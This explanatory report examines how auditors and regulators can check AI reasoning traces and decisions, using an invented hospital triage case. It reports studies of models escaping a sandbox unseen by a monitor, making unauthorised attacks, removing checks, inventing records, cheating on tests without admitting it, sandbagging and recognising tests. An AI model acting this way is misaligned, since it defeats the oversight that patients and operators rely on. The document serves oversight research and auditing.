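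| Claim | How it could fail in the triage case | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the trace later | The developer deletes "Give reflux as the reason" after a complaint | A digital fingerprint, sent in advance |
| The stated model wrote it | A cheaper model handled the request, or someone wrote the text afterwards | Replay, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof |
| The records include every run | The developer supplies 4,999 of the month's 5,000 traces | The hospital's own list of requests |
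| The trace reflects the real reasoning | The patient's sex caused the downgrade, and the 20% limit had no effect | None of the methods in this section |

These failures can be accidental. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that when some companies ran the Kimi K2 model, its tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

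### Has anyone edited the trace?

The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string called a hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If a developer sends an auditor the hash of a trace today, the developer cannot substitute an edited version next year without the auditor noticing. The auditor cannot read the trace from the hash, but someone could guess the text of a short trace and confirm the guess by hashing it. To prevent this, the developer should add a random number to each trace before hashing it.

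A hash tree covers many traces at once. With four traces, A to D, the developer hashes each one and then hashes the results in pairs:

root = H(H(h_A, h_B), H(h_C, h_D))

To check A later, the auditor needs only A, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D.

Suppose a developer commits to 1,048,576 (2^20) traces. The developer hashes each trace, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs. Each round halves the number of hashes, so after 20 rounds only the root is left, and the developer sends it to the auditor. Months later, the auditor picks trace number 700,000. The developer hands over that trace and 20 other hashes, one from the neighbouring branch at each level. The auditor hashes the trace, combines the result with each of the 20 hashes in turn and compares the final value with the root. If they match, the trace is unchanged. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and doubling the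 number of traces would add only one more hash.

This shows only that the trace existed in this form when the developer sent the root. The developer could have committed to a false trace or left an unfavorable one out of the tree. If it sends one root a month, it also has up to a month to edit a trace after something goes wrong. Sending the hospital a hash with every answer would remove that opportunity.

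Ansari describes signatures that Anthropic and Google already attach to reasoning blocks so that their own systems can detect tampering when a customer sends a block back. An outsider cannot use these signatures to verify where a trace came from, so an auditor would still have to rely on the developer's word.

### Replaying the run

To test whether the stated model wrote a trace, an auditor can run that model again on the same input and compare the results. The auditor should choose a random sample only after the developer has committed to its traces, or the developer could prepare the right ones. If someone had substituted 1% of the traces, and replay always exposed a substitute, 300 replays would find at least one with about 95% probability:

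1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Random sampling is very unlikely to catch a single forgery. If the developer replaced only the triage patient's trace out of 1,048,576, replaying 300 traces at random would have about a 0.03% chance of including it. After an incident, the auditor should therefore replay the trace from that incident.

Replaying a model's run often produces different text even when the original trace is genuine. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice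 switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

Most commercial models also choose their words partly at random. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the developer and the auditor share a seed, the number that determines the random choices. The auditor feeds the whole recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen. This is faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the positions in parallel. The score for each token is:

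δ = (ℓ₁ + T × g₁) − (ℓ₂ + T × g₂)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is random noise produced from the seed, and T controls how random the choices are. The first bracket is for the token the auditor's copy ranks highest, and the second is for the token in the trace. If they are the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the trace has "urgent", with a total of 14.30, where the auditor's copy ranks "very" highest, with a total of 14.32. A gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 5 would be suspicious. The auditor averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with genuine runs on trusted machines.

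In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated the full model from a compressed version that stored each number in 4 bits. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For example, when honest runs came from two types of chip, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in randomness on one model.

The developer and the auditor must also match details of their software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that some programs skip the random draw when only one word remains after unlikely options are filtered out. If the auditor's copy makes that draw anyway, its later draws can differ from the developer's. Developers can reduce the rounding problem by making their servers deterministic. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a way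 to do this. It also proposes an alternative in which the server generates text normally, checks it and goes back if it finds a mismatch.

Other schemes compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity instead of its word choices. These can detect a compressed model from two tokens, but they are poor at catching invented traces. A dishonest developer could write a harmless trace by hand, run the real model over it and record fingerprints that would match. The shared seed is therefore the more important safeguard for trace audits.

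Replay requires the model's weights, the full input and any results from tools. For a closed model, it would probably have to happen on the developer's premises, on a machine the auditor trusts. The developer would also need to keep old versions of the model and its software for as long as patients can bring claims. A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company could start now by sending requests with randomness turned off and replaying them on a trusted copy.

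If the developer won't cooperate at all, the hospital can only run statistical tests on the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that such tests are poor at detecting compressed models, and that a company can weaken them further by substituting another model only some of the time.

### Trusting the hardware

Some processors have a secure area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The chip can sign a statement identifying the software and model weights it loaded, a process called attestation. If the attested software also hashed each trace as the model wrote it, the auditor would have evidence for the first two claims without repeating any work.

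*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes hardware attestation as the most robust defence against a company that secretly swaps models. But an auditor who receives a signed hash of the software and weights must know which hash to expect. According to the paper, this requires open-source components and a way to distribute or verify the hashes. A developer is unlikely to publish the software that runs its best model, so an evaluator with access might have to inspect it and register the hash. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and attestation covers only runs on the attested machine.

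According to Ansari, Google and Amazon already offer secure computing environments, and Nvidia's recent AI chips support them. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon don't offer customers attested inference through their model APIs. Ansari attributes this to product decisions and estimates that attested inference could be available in two to three years.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a model with particular weights produced a given text from a given input. A *zero-knowledge* proof does so without revealing the weights or other secrets. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip or rerun the model, but producing the proof takes far more computation than generating the trace.

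In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered such proofs impractical. They reported that one system, zkLLM, took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They also cited an estimate that a 2,000-token response would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 to prove. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a separate proof for each token, and a prover can cover a finished text in a single proof.

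The newest results are much better. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint from the company MoonMath.ai, reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. If the hospital's 5,000 monthly runs were all this long, proving them would cost about $320 at the reported 6.4 cents each.

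However, Sable proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The hospital would reach that number in under four months. The proofs also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the hospital would have to use that version. Its top-ranked next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions, so any safety tests of the ordinary model would need repeating.

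Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a much larger model. By default, each proof checks only one token and does not check random choices. If a company cut a reply short, the shorter version would still pass. A Sable proof covers the whole reply and the point at which it stopped, which matters if someone might remove the end of a trace.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove that responses from commercial APIs are genuine without revealing hidden reasoning or changing how the company runs its model. A hospital would need such a method, but this one comes from a single independent researcher, its main reported test used a very small model, and part of the argument that the reasoning stays secret remains unproven.

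Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the company commit to the values inside the model during a run and then reveal only a small, random part of them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also uses a lightweight commitment. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a full proof by layer, which keeps each piece small, but proving the attention step (where the model relates words to one another) takes longer as the model gets wider.

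| Method | Largest model in the reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, as described by Solberg | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters for the main test | About 450 seconds |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, against 388.3 seconds to prove with zkLLM |
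| *TensorCommitments* | 13 billion parameters | Adds about 1% to the time taken to generate 512 tokens |

These figures come from different models and hardware, and the methods prove different things, so the table is not a ranking.

### Finding missing runs

Replays and proofs cannot reveal a run that the developer left off the list. The hospital can make its own list for its cases if it receives a hash with every answer. At the end of the month, it can check that each of its 5,000 hashes is in the developer's tree, without reading any traces.

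The developer might still run the model several times on one request and record only the trace that looks best. A random seed that the developer cannot choose would prevent this, because each request would then have only one valid result, apart from rounding differences. Sable derives its seed partly from a number the customer supplies.

Nobody outside a developer has such a list for its internal agents, including those in the Hugging Face incident. Sensors that measure electricity use might eventually reveal computing missing from the logs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an event on checking AI systems without full access, covered analog sensors alongside cryptographic methods. But Ansari rates power monitoring for individual requests as speculative, and a few hidden runs would be very hard to pick out in a large data centre.

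The hospital's bill can help the auditor find gaps in a trace. If the hospital paid for 1,024 hidden reasoning tokens and the auditor receives 700, part of the trace is probably missing. The developer reported the count at the time, so it cannot easily change the figure later.

The token count may have been wrong from the start, though. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for when a company increases the number of hidden tokens without necessarily improving the answer. A genuine trace can also be inflated if the company adds an instruction that makes the model reason longer than it needs to.

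*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a trace's token count without showing the auditor the whole trace. The developer uses software the auditor specifies to convert each token and the passage around it into numerical summaries of their meaning, then puts these in a hash tree. The auditor opens a small sample to check the count and whether the text is relevant to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated traces, but 40.1% when the developer had forged only 10% of the tokens.

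*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, a method that predicts the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer. In one setting, 63.81% of its predictions were within 33% of the true figure. For a 1,000-token trace, that margin runs from about 670 to 1,330 tokens, so PALACE would easily miss the removal of a damaging sentence. It also needs the developer to supply sample traces. *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that neither CoIn nor PALACE can guarantee an accurate count while the developer controls the evidence.

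### What could a regulator require now?

In a September 2026 review, Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that 15 already rely on technology that a major company runs commercially. The ratings cover only whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator, and most of the technology works only if the company running the model cooperates.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap for a trace audit |
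|---|---|---|
| Signed reasoning blocks | Deployable now | Outsiders cannot verify the signatures |
| Counts of reasoning tokens | Deployable now | The developer reports its own count |
| Attested inference | Two to three years | The major model APIs do not offer it |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Five to ten years | No commercial product |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years | Cost at the scale of leading models |

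The rating for zero-knowledge proofs predates Sable and now looks somewhat pessimistic for open-weight models, although Sable still lacks the zero-knowledge part. The rating is easier to defend for closed models because they need secrecy as well as speed.

Hash trees and replay, which the table does not include, are probably the best place for a regulator to start. A rule could require developers to send a hash with every answer in a covered use and to keep the seed and model version. The hashes would cost almost nothing and need no new technology. An evaluator working at the developer could then replay a random sample each year, along with any trace involved in an investigation.

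### Does a genuine trace make sense?

A genuine trace can still be misleading. GPT-6 Astra's trace about sunlight on a wooden desk would pass every check above because the model did write it.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes having several auditors check whether the steps in a trace are sound. The scheme splits a trace into segments and gives each to a computer program, a language model or a person, depending on the kind of reasoning. No auditor sees enough to reconstruct the whole trace. The auditors commit to their votes before revealing them, so they cannot copy each other, and a public ledger records the result. The paper claims that the scheme gives correct results even when up to 30% of participants are malicious.

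That guarantee depends on combining many votes. In one of their examples, honest human auditors are wrong 30% of the time and one in ten auditors is malicious. A majority of three people would reach the right verdict on a segment only about 69% of the time. Combining the verdicts on all the segments makes the overall verdict more reliable, but it might let a trace pass with one bad step among many good ones, and in triage one bad step can make the final decision wrong.

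The company or customer seeking the audit submits the trace, so the scheme also assumes that the trace is authentic. Splitting the text creates another problem in the triage case, where the warning sign is the order of events. An auditor who received only the line "Reflux is documented" would have no reason to object.

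## What other technical evidence could replace a hidden trace?

No single method does everything a readable trace can do, but two would have suited the triage case well. Without the developer's help, the hospital could check the assistant's decisions against clinical rules and test whether those decisions change when one detail about a patient changes. Examining the model's internals or training it to report its own misconduct requires access to the model, which only the developer of a closed model has.

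### Five sources of evidence, and how each could weaken

*Loss of Oversight*, a report published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, is the broadest survey of these methods. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities. The table lists the report's five sources of evidence, with details from a summary by its lead author, Jordan Taylor.

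| Source | What it offers now | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | A basic level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, and tests before release | Models recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Written reasoning | The most informative signal for monitors | Models do more of their reasoning inside their layers |
| Internal activations and circuits | Simple probes, which have begun to enter commercial use | Further training may change how a model represents a concept |
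| Memory | Notes stored as text, which people can read | Models store memories as numbers, or keep changing their own weights between sessions |
| Honesty training | Early attempts to make models confess to misconduct | Models may be honest only in situations like those in training |

The report concludes, based on judgement of the literature and interviews rather than measurement, that current oversight will probably erode unless developers act to preserve it. A "likely" problem is one judged to have a 55% to 75% chance of reaching its rated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. The experts disagreed on important points, such as whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing methods largely work well on today's systems.

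AISI has since measured some of the properties that oversight depends on. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties were weakening in tests of new models, some faster than the team had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The primer includes ordinary mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, which suits the hospital because its assistant endangered a patient while following instructions.

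### Watching what the system does

An action monitor is given a record of what a model did, but not the model's reasoning. Each time the model uses a tool, the monitor checks whether the request and the result fit the task. If they look suspicious, the surrounding software can block the action, undo it or make the model try again.

The hospital doesn't need permission to do this, because the assistant's tool calls and answers pass through the hospital's own software. In the triage case, the record would show that the assistant looked up the patient's history, checked the beds and proposed "urgent". A general-purpose monitor probably wouldn't flag any of that.

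A clinical rule would do better. If the assistant ranked a patient over 50 with upper abdominal pain and either sweating or jaw ache below "very urgent", the hospital's software could hold the case until a doctor had reviewed it. (This rule is invented, and clinicians would need to test a real one.) The rule would have stopped the downgrade while the patient was still in the waiting room, without using a trace, but it would miss any heart attack whose symptoms it didn't include.

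Monitoring is harder when an agent has more freedom. Guan and colleagues found that monitors usually do better with traces than with actions alone. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on AISI's December results, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

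The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps, so simple misconduct is the hardest to catch here too.

Deployers may also struggle to run such monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that businesses from banking to healthcare lack the infrastructure that regulators assume they have, partly because several companies hold the relevant records. They also cite Anthropic's finding that checking a model's output in real time can raise running costs by more than 20%. A few fixed clinical rules would cost far less, which is another reason for a hospital to start with them.

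A hospital that relies on the developer's monitor should ask how often harmful cases reach a human reviewer. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attack transcripts, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

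### Testing the assistant on chosen cases

Behavioural testing means giving a model chosen inputs and examining what it does. In a paired test for bias against women, the hospital could run each of 500 invented cases through the assistant twice, once with the patient described as a man and once as a woman. Suppose the assistant gives both versions the same priority in 460 cases. In the other 40, it ranks the woman lower 29 times and the man lower 11 times.

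Some of these differences would be random, but random differences should favour men about as often as women. If sex made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 11 would occur less than 1% of the time. The hospital would therefore have good evidence that the patient's sex affects the assistant's decisions. It would not know whether sex affected the decision about a particular woman, and paired tests only detect effects that someone has thought to test for.

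Outside evaluators can run more demanding tests if the developer cooperates. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the classifiers that block hacking switched off (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Only OpenAI could switch them off at that stage, so an ordinary customer could not have run this test. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not damage any real system. Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

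OpenAI's auditor agents searched for failures and found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. But РБК-Україна notes that the results of such searches depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often the failures happen in real use.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of the coding agent Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although most people worry that models will behave better than usual when tested.

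What the models thought the test was for may explain the result. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded in 22.8%, possibly because they mistook the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases were only roughly matched, and that six models is a small sample.

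They could study these guesses because the models wrote them in their traces. An auditor without traces would see the same poor results but have much less idea what caused them. Auditors sometimes need traces to interpret behavioural tests, so these tests are a weaker substitute for traces than they first appear.

A hospital can reduce the problem by basing its test cases on real, de-identified records and sending them through the normal system on ordinary days, marked so that staff don't expect the patients to arrive. The simulated replies from its bed database must also be realistic. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool replies can reveal a simulation even when it is based on real conversations.

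### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. To build one for triage, the developer could run the model on thousands of patient descriptions that doctors had labelled as possible heart attacks or not. It would record the activations at one layer and then fit a formula that separates the two groups:

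score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in it, and b is a constant. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The probe takes very little computing power because the model has already calculated the activations.

In the triage case, if such a probe detected a possible heart attack while the answer mentioned only reflux, the hospital could call a doctor even if the model had written no trace. The alarm would show that the model had probably registered the danger, but not why it chose "urgent". The probe would also miss conditions that the developer had not trained it to find, and the developer would have to recheck it after each update.

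Whether staff could use the probe depends on its false alarms. Suppose that the hospital's 5,000 monthly runs include 10 dangerous downgrades, and that the developer offers two thresholds. (These rates are invented.)

| Threshold | Dangerous downgrades caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Alarms for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 5% | About 250 | About 29 |
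| High | 6 of 10 | 0.5% | About 25 | About 5 |

OpenAI can accept many false alarms from its own probes because another model checks the alarms first. In an emergency department, 250 false alarms a month would mean about eight interruptions a day, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. But with the high threshold, the probe would miss four dangerous downgrades instead of one.

Customers of a hosted model do not receive its activations, so only the developer or an evaluator with deep access can run a probe. With an open-weight model, the hospital could train a probe itself or hire someone to do it. *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*, a post on LessWrong, points out that businesses remain responsible for their agents' failures and cannot wait for better-behaved models. This is a reasonable argument for choosing an open-weight model for high-stakes uses, if it performs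 the medical task well enough.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

A probe can show that a pattern is present, but researchers need other interpretability methods to find out what the pattern does. They could suppress the pattern that represents the patient's sex, run the case again and see whether the priority changes. They could also try to follow the circuit, the chain of connections through which one pattern affects others and eventually the answer.

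This could in principle reveal the real cause of the downgrade, which a trace might not show accurately. But Taylor says the more advanced methods are still experimental and not mature enough for broad use where safety is critical. Experts also disagree about how far models use concepts that people don't have, and what this would mean for oversight. If nobody could name what the parts of a circuit represented, the circuit would be hard to explain to a hospital, let alone a patient.

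Looking for an effect of sex takes less work with the hospital's paired tests than with interpretability. Interpretability would be more useful when the assistant makes strange decisions and nobody knows which detail to change in a paired test.

### Asking the model to report itself

The simplest way to learn whether a model has misbehaved is to ask it, but current models often give poor answers. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their traces did not make up for this, because some models wrote hardly any reasoning about the step in question.

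Developers are trying to improve on this by training models to confess when they cheat. Many of the experts AISI interviewed thought that, with enough effort, this training could become a central part of oversight as written reasoning becomes less necessary. The main doubt is whether it carries over to real use. During training, the developer knows whether the model cheated and can reward an honest confession. In a hospital, nobody may know the right answer, and the model may have learned to confess only when someone is likely to catch it.

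Even an honest model can report only what it recognises as misconduct. The triage assistant applied a limit that the hospital had set, so it might truthfully report that it had broken no rules. The hospital would learn more from a specific question, such as whether anything besides the patient's symptoms affected her priority. The hospital can ask this without the developer's help, but it depends on the developer to train the model to answer honestly. If the patient's sex affected the result but the model did not represent it as a reason, honesty training would not make the model report the bias.

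### Hiding a flaw to test the auditors

Researchers can use an auditing game to compare these methods. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Taylor writes that investigators can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of it. They can examine the model's internals, or write the first words of its reply and let it continue. Flaws that a model isn't aware of are usually much harder to find, and Taylor puts the most difficult of AISI's sandbagging models in this group. A learned bias against women might well belong there too.

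For triage, the developer could prepare ten versions of the assistant and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to train it to downgrade women. Different auditors, each using one method, would then try to identify the biased versions. An auditor who only guessed would classify at least seven of the ten correctly about 17% of the time, and at least nine about 1% of the time. Seven correct answers would therefore be weak evidence that a method works, and the developer would need more versions to compare methods with similar accuracy. Success would also be limited evidence that a method can find natural biases, because a deliberately planted flaw may be easier to find than one that training produced by accident.

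### What could the hospital do alone?

| Check | Who could run it | What it could reveal in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical rules | Hospital | That this patient needed a doctor's attention |
| Paired invented patients | Hospital | Whether sex or the 20% limit affects priorities in general |
| Comparison with later diagnoses | Hospital | How many heart patients the assistant ranked too low |
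| Self-report | Hospital can ask; developer must do the training | Factors that the model recognises and admits |
| Activation probe | Developer, or a hospital with an open-weight model | That the model had registered a possible heart attack |
| Wider interpretability | Specialists with access to the model's weights | Possibly the cause of the downgrade |

The hospital could therefore catch many dangerous decisions and find some general biases without seeing a trace. It would have much more trouble explaining a particular past decision. If the original run depended partly on chance, running the case again might not produce the same priority.

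### When several checks fail together

A developer might use four of these checks and claim that harm could happen only if all four failed. If each check misses 20% of harmful runs and their failures are unrelated, all four will miss only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the failures may have a common cause. Suppose that 10% of harmful runs have some feature that defeats every check. Each check could still miss 20% overall, but the share that gets past all of them would be:

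c + (1 − c) × qⁿ = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111⁴ ≈ 10%

In this formula, c is the share of harmful runs that no check can catch, q is each check's miss rate on the remaining runs, and n is the number of checks. The combined miss rate is about 60 times higher than the developer's claim implies, and a fifth check that also can't catch the runs counted in c would barely lower it.

In the triage case, the 20% limit could be the common cause of failure. If everyone accepts the limit as a legitimate rule, the action monitor will pass a downgrade that follows it, the assistant will have no misconduct to report, and a test based on hospital policy will mark its answers correct. For more capable agents, a common cause could be the ability to recognise tests, which would undermine behavioural tests, auditing games and honesty training together.

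When AI developers use AI to write their checks, they also risk giving those checks the AI's weaknesses. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that a coding agent's blind spots can pass into the tests meant to catch its mistakes, and that human reviewers tend to accept the agent's explanation of its work.

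Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods tend to fail for the same reasons. He also wants developers to keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that each can check the others independently. When a developer's safety case combines several methods, a regulator could ask the developer to test them all on the same 100 planted cases and report the results. If each method missed 20 cases, and all of them missed the same ten, treating the methods as independent would overstate how much they catch together.

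Patients' later outcomes are the hospital's most independent evidence. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the US standards body, which found that people monitoring AI systems in live use often lack reliable correct answers at scale to check outputs against. A hospital is better placed than most deployers, because an ECG or a blood test will eventually identify many of the heart attacks that the assistant missed, and neither test depends on the model or on the 20% limit. The hospital would also need records from other hospitals and the death register to count the patients who went home with a diagnosis of reflux and never came back.

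## How do safety regulators approve systems they cannot see inside?

Safety regulators rarely ask for an explanation of each decision. They usually ask the maker to define the system's job and operating conditions, show good results under those conditions, and report what goes wrong later. Some also audit the company. This approach suits an opaque system with a stable job, so it could cover much of what the hospital's triage assistant does. It suits a general-purpose agent much less well, and US bank regulators have left such agents out of their guidance on models.

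### Medical devices

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices, including some software, may go on sale. The maker states an intended use and submits evidence that the device is safe and effective for it. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker need only show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence for a triage tool might compare the priorities it assigned with patients' final diagnoses. The FDA could accept this evidence without knowing why the tool gave a particular patient a particular priority.

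Software that changes after approval is harder to regulate. Since late 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A triage firm might plan to retrain its model each year and release the new version only if it catches at least 95% of the heart attacks in a secret test set. If the FDA approved that plan, the firm would not need to submit a new application for each version.

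Such a plan works best for a firm that controls its own model. A firm that rents a general-purpose model cannot describe an update that the developer hasn't announced. The plan also might not cover the hospital's 20% limit, which the hospital could add after approval without changing the firm's software.

US law also exempts some software for clinicians from the device rules if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An explanation can therefore help determine whether the FDA examines the software at all. "Probable acid reflux" looks like a basis the nurse could review, although the trace suggests the bed limit mattered more. Emergency triage software might fail the other conditions, but the exemption shows why it is dangerous to accept a displayed reason without checking it.

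In the UK, organisations called approved bodies check higher-risk medical devices before sale, and manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare compliance themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system. Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have jointly published principles on pre-agreed change plans. The MHRA's AI Airlock scheme lets companies test products that don't fit the existing rules well.

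When a medical device may have caused a patient's death, investigators have the patient's record, the incident reports and whatever logs the device's maker kept. A US hospital must report such a death to the FDA and the maker within 10 working days, but the report does not have to explain how the device's software reached its answer.

### Aviation

Engineers can trace each part of conventional aircraft software back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network because it learns its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a substitute called learning assurance in a March 2024 concept paper. It began consulting on more formal guidance in November 2025.

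For example, the applicant for a camera system that finds the runway first defines the system's operating range, such as the light, weather, distance and angle of approach. The applicant then has to show that the data cover this range, that the model works on images it has not seen, and that the software installed in the aircraft behaves like the model the engineers tested. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it assumes the model stops learning before approval.

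EASA asks for different kinds of explanation for different people. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find a fault, while a pilot needs an explanation short enough to use in flight. A hospital could similarly give auditors detailed explanations and nurses short ones.

### Driverless cars

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the rules were expected to take effect about a month later.

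The manufacturer's main task is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes how the manufacturer supports this case. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the car may drive, including road types, speed limits and weather, and tests it in simulation, on tracks and on public roads. It also runs a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and fixing hazards, which internal and external auditors check periodically. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety problems to the authorities.

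The draft set no numerical thresholds. For example, it required that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but did not set a maximum number of crashes per million miles. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and reporting than on pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. This flexibility makes sense for a system that will meet situations nobody tested, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case. Official guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft due for more work in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

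Who reviews the safety evidence also varies by country. In the EU, a public authority tests and approves a vehicle before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley expects that the US, although it supported the UN rules, will almost certainly not write them into its regulations.

### Banks and securities firms

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan. In April 2026, the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation in three parts. The bank assesses whether the model's design makes sense, compares its output with real outcomes, and keeps checking it as customers and markets change. For a credit score, the bank would compare predicted defaults with actual ones. Where theory is little help, the bank can use interpretability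 methods or compare one model with another.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to force changes. Even when a supplier withholds its code, data or methods, the guidance still calls for the bank to validate what it buys. A hospital using a model with hidden reasoning traces is in the same position as that bank.

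However, the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads the same loan application. Banks must choose suitable controls for the language model under their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

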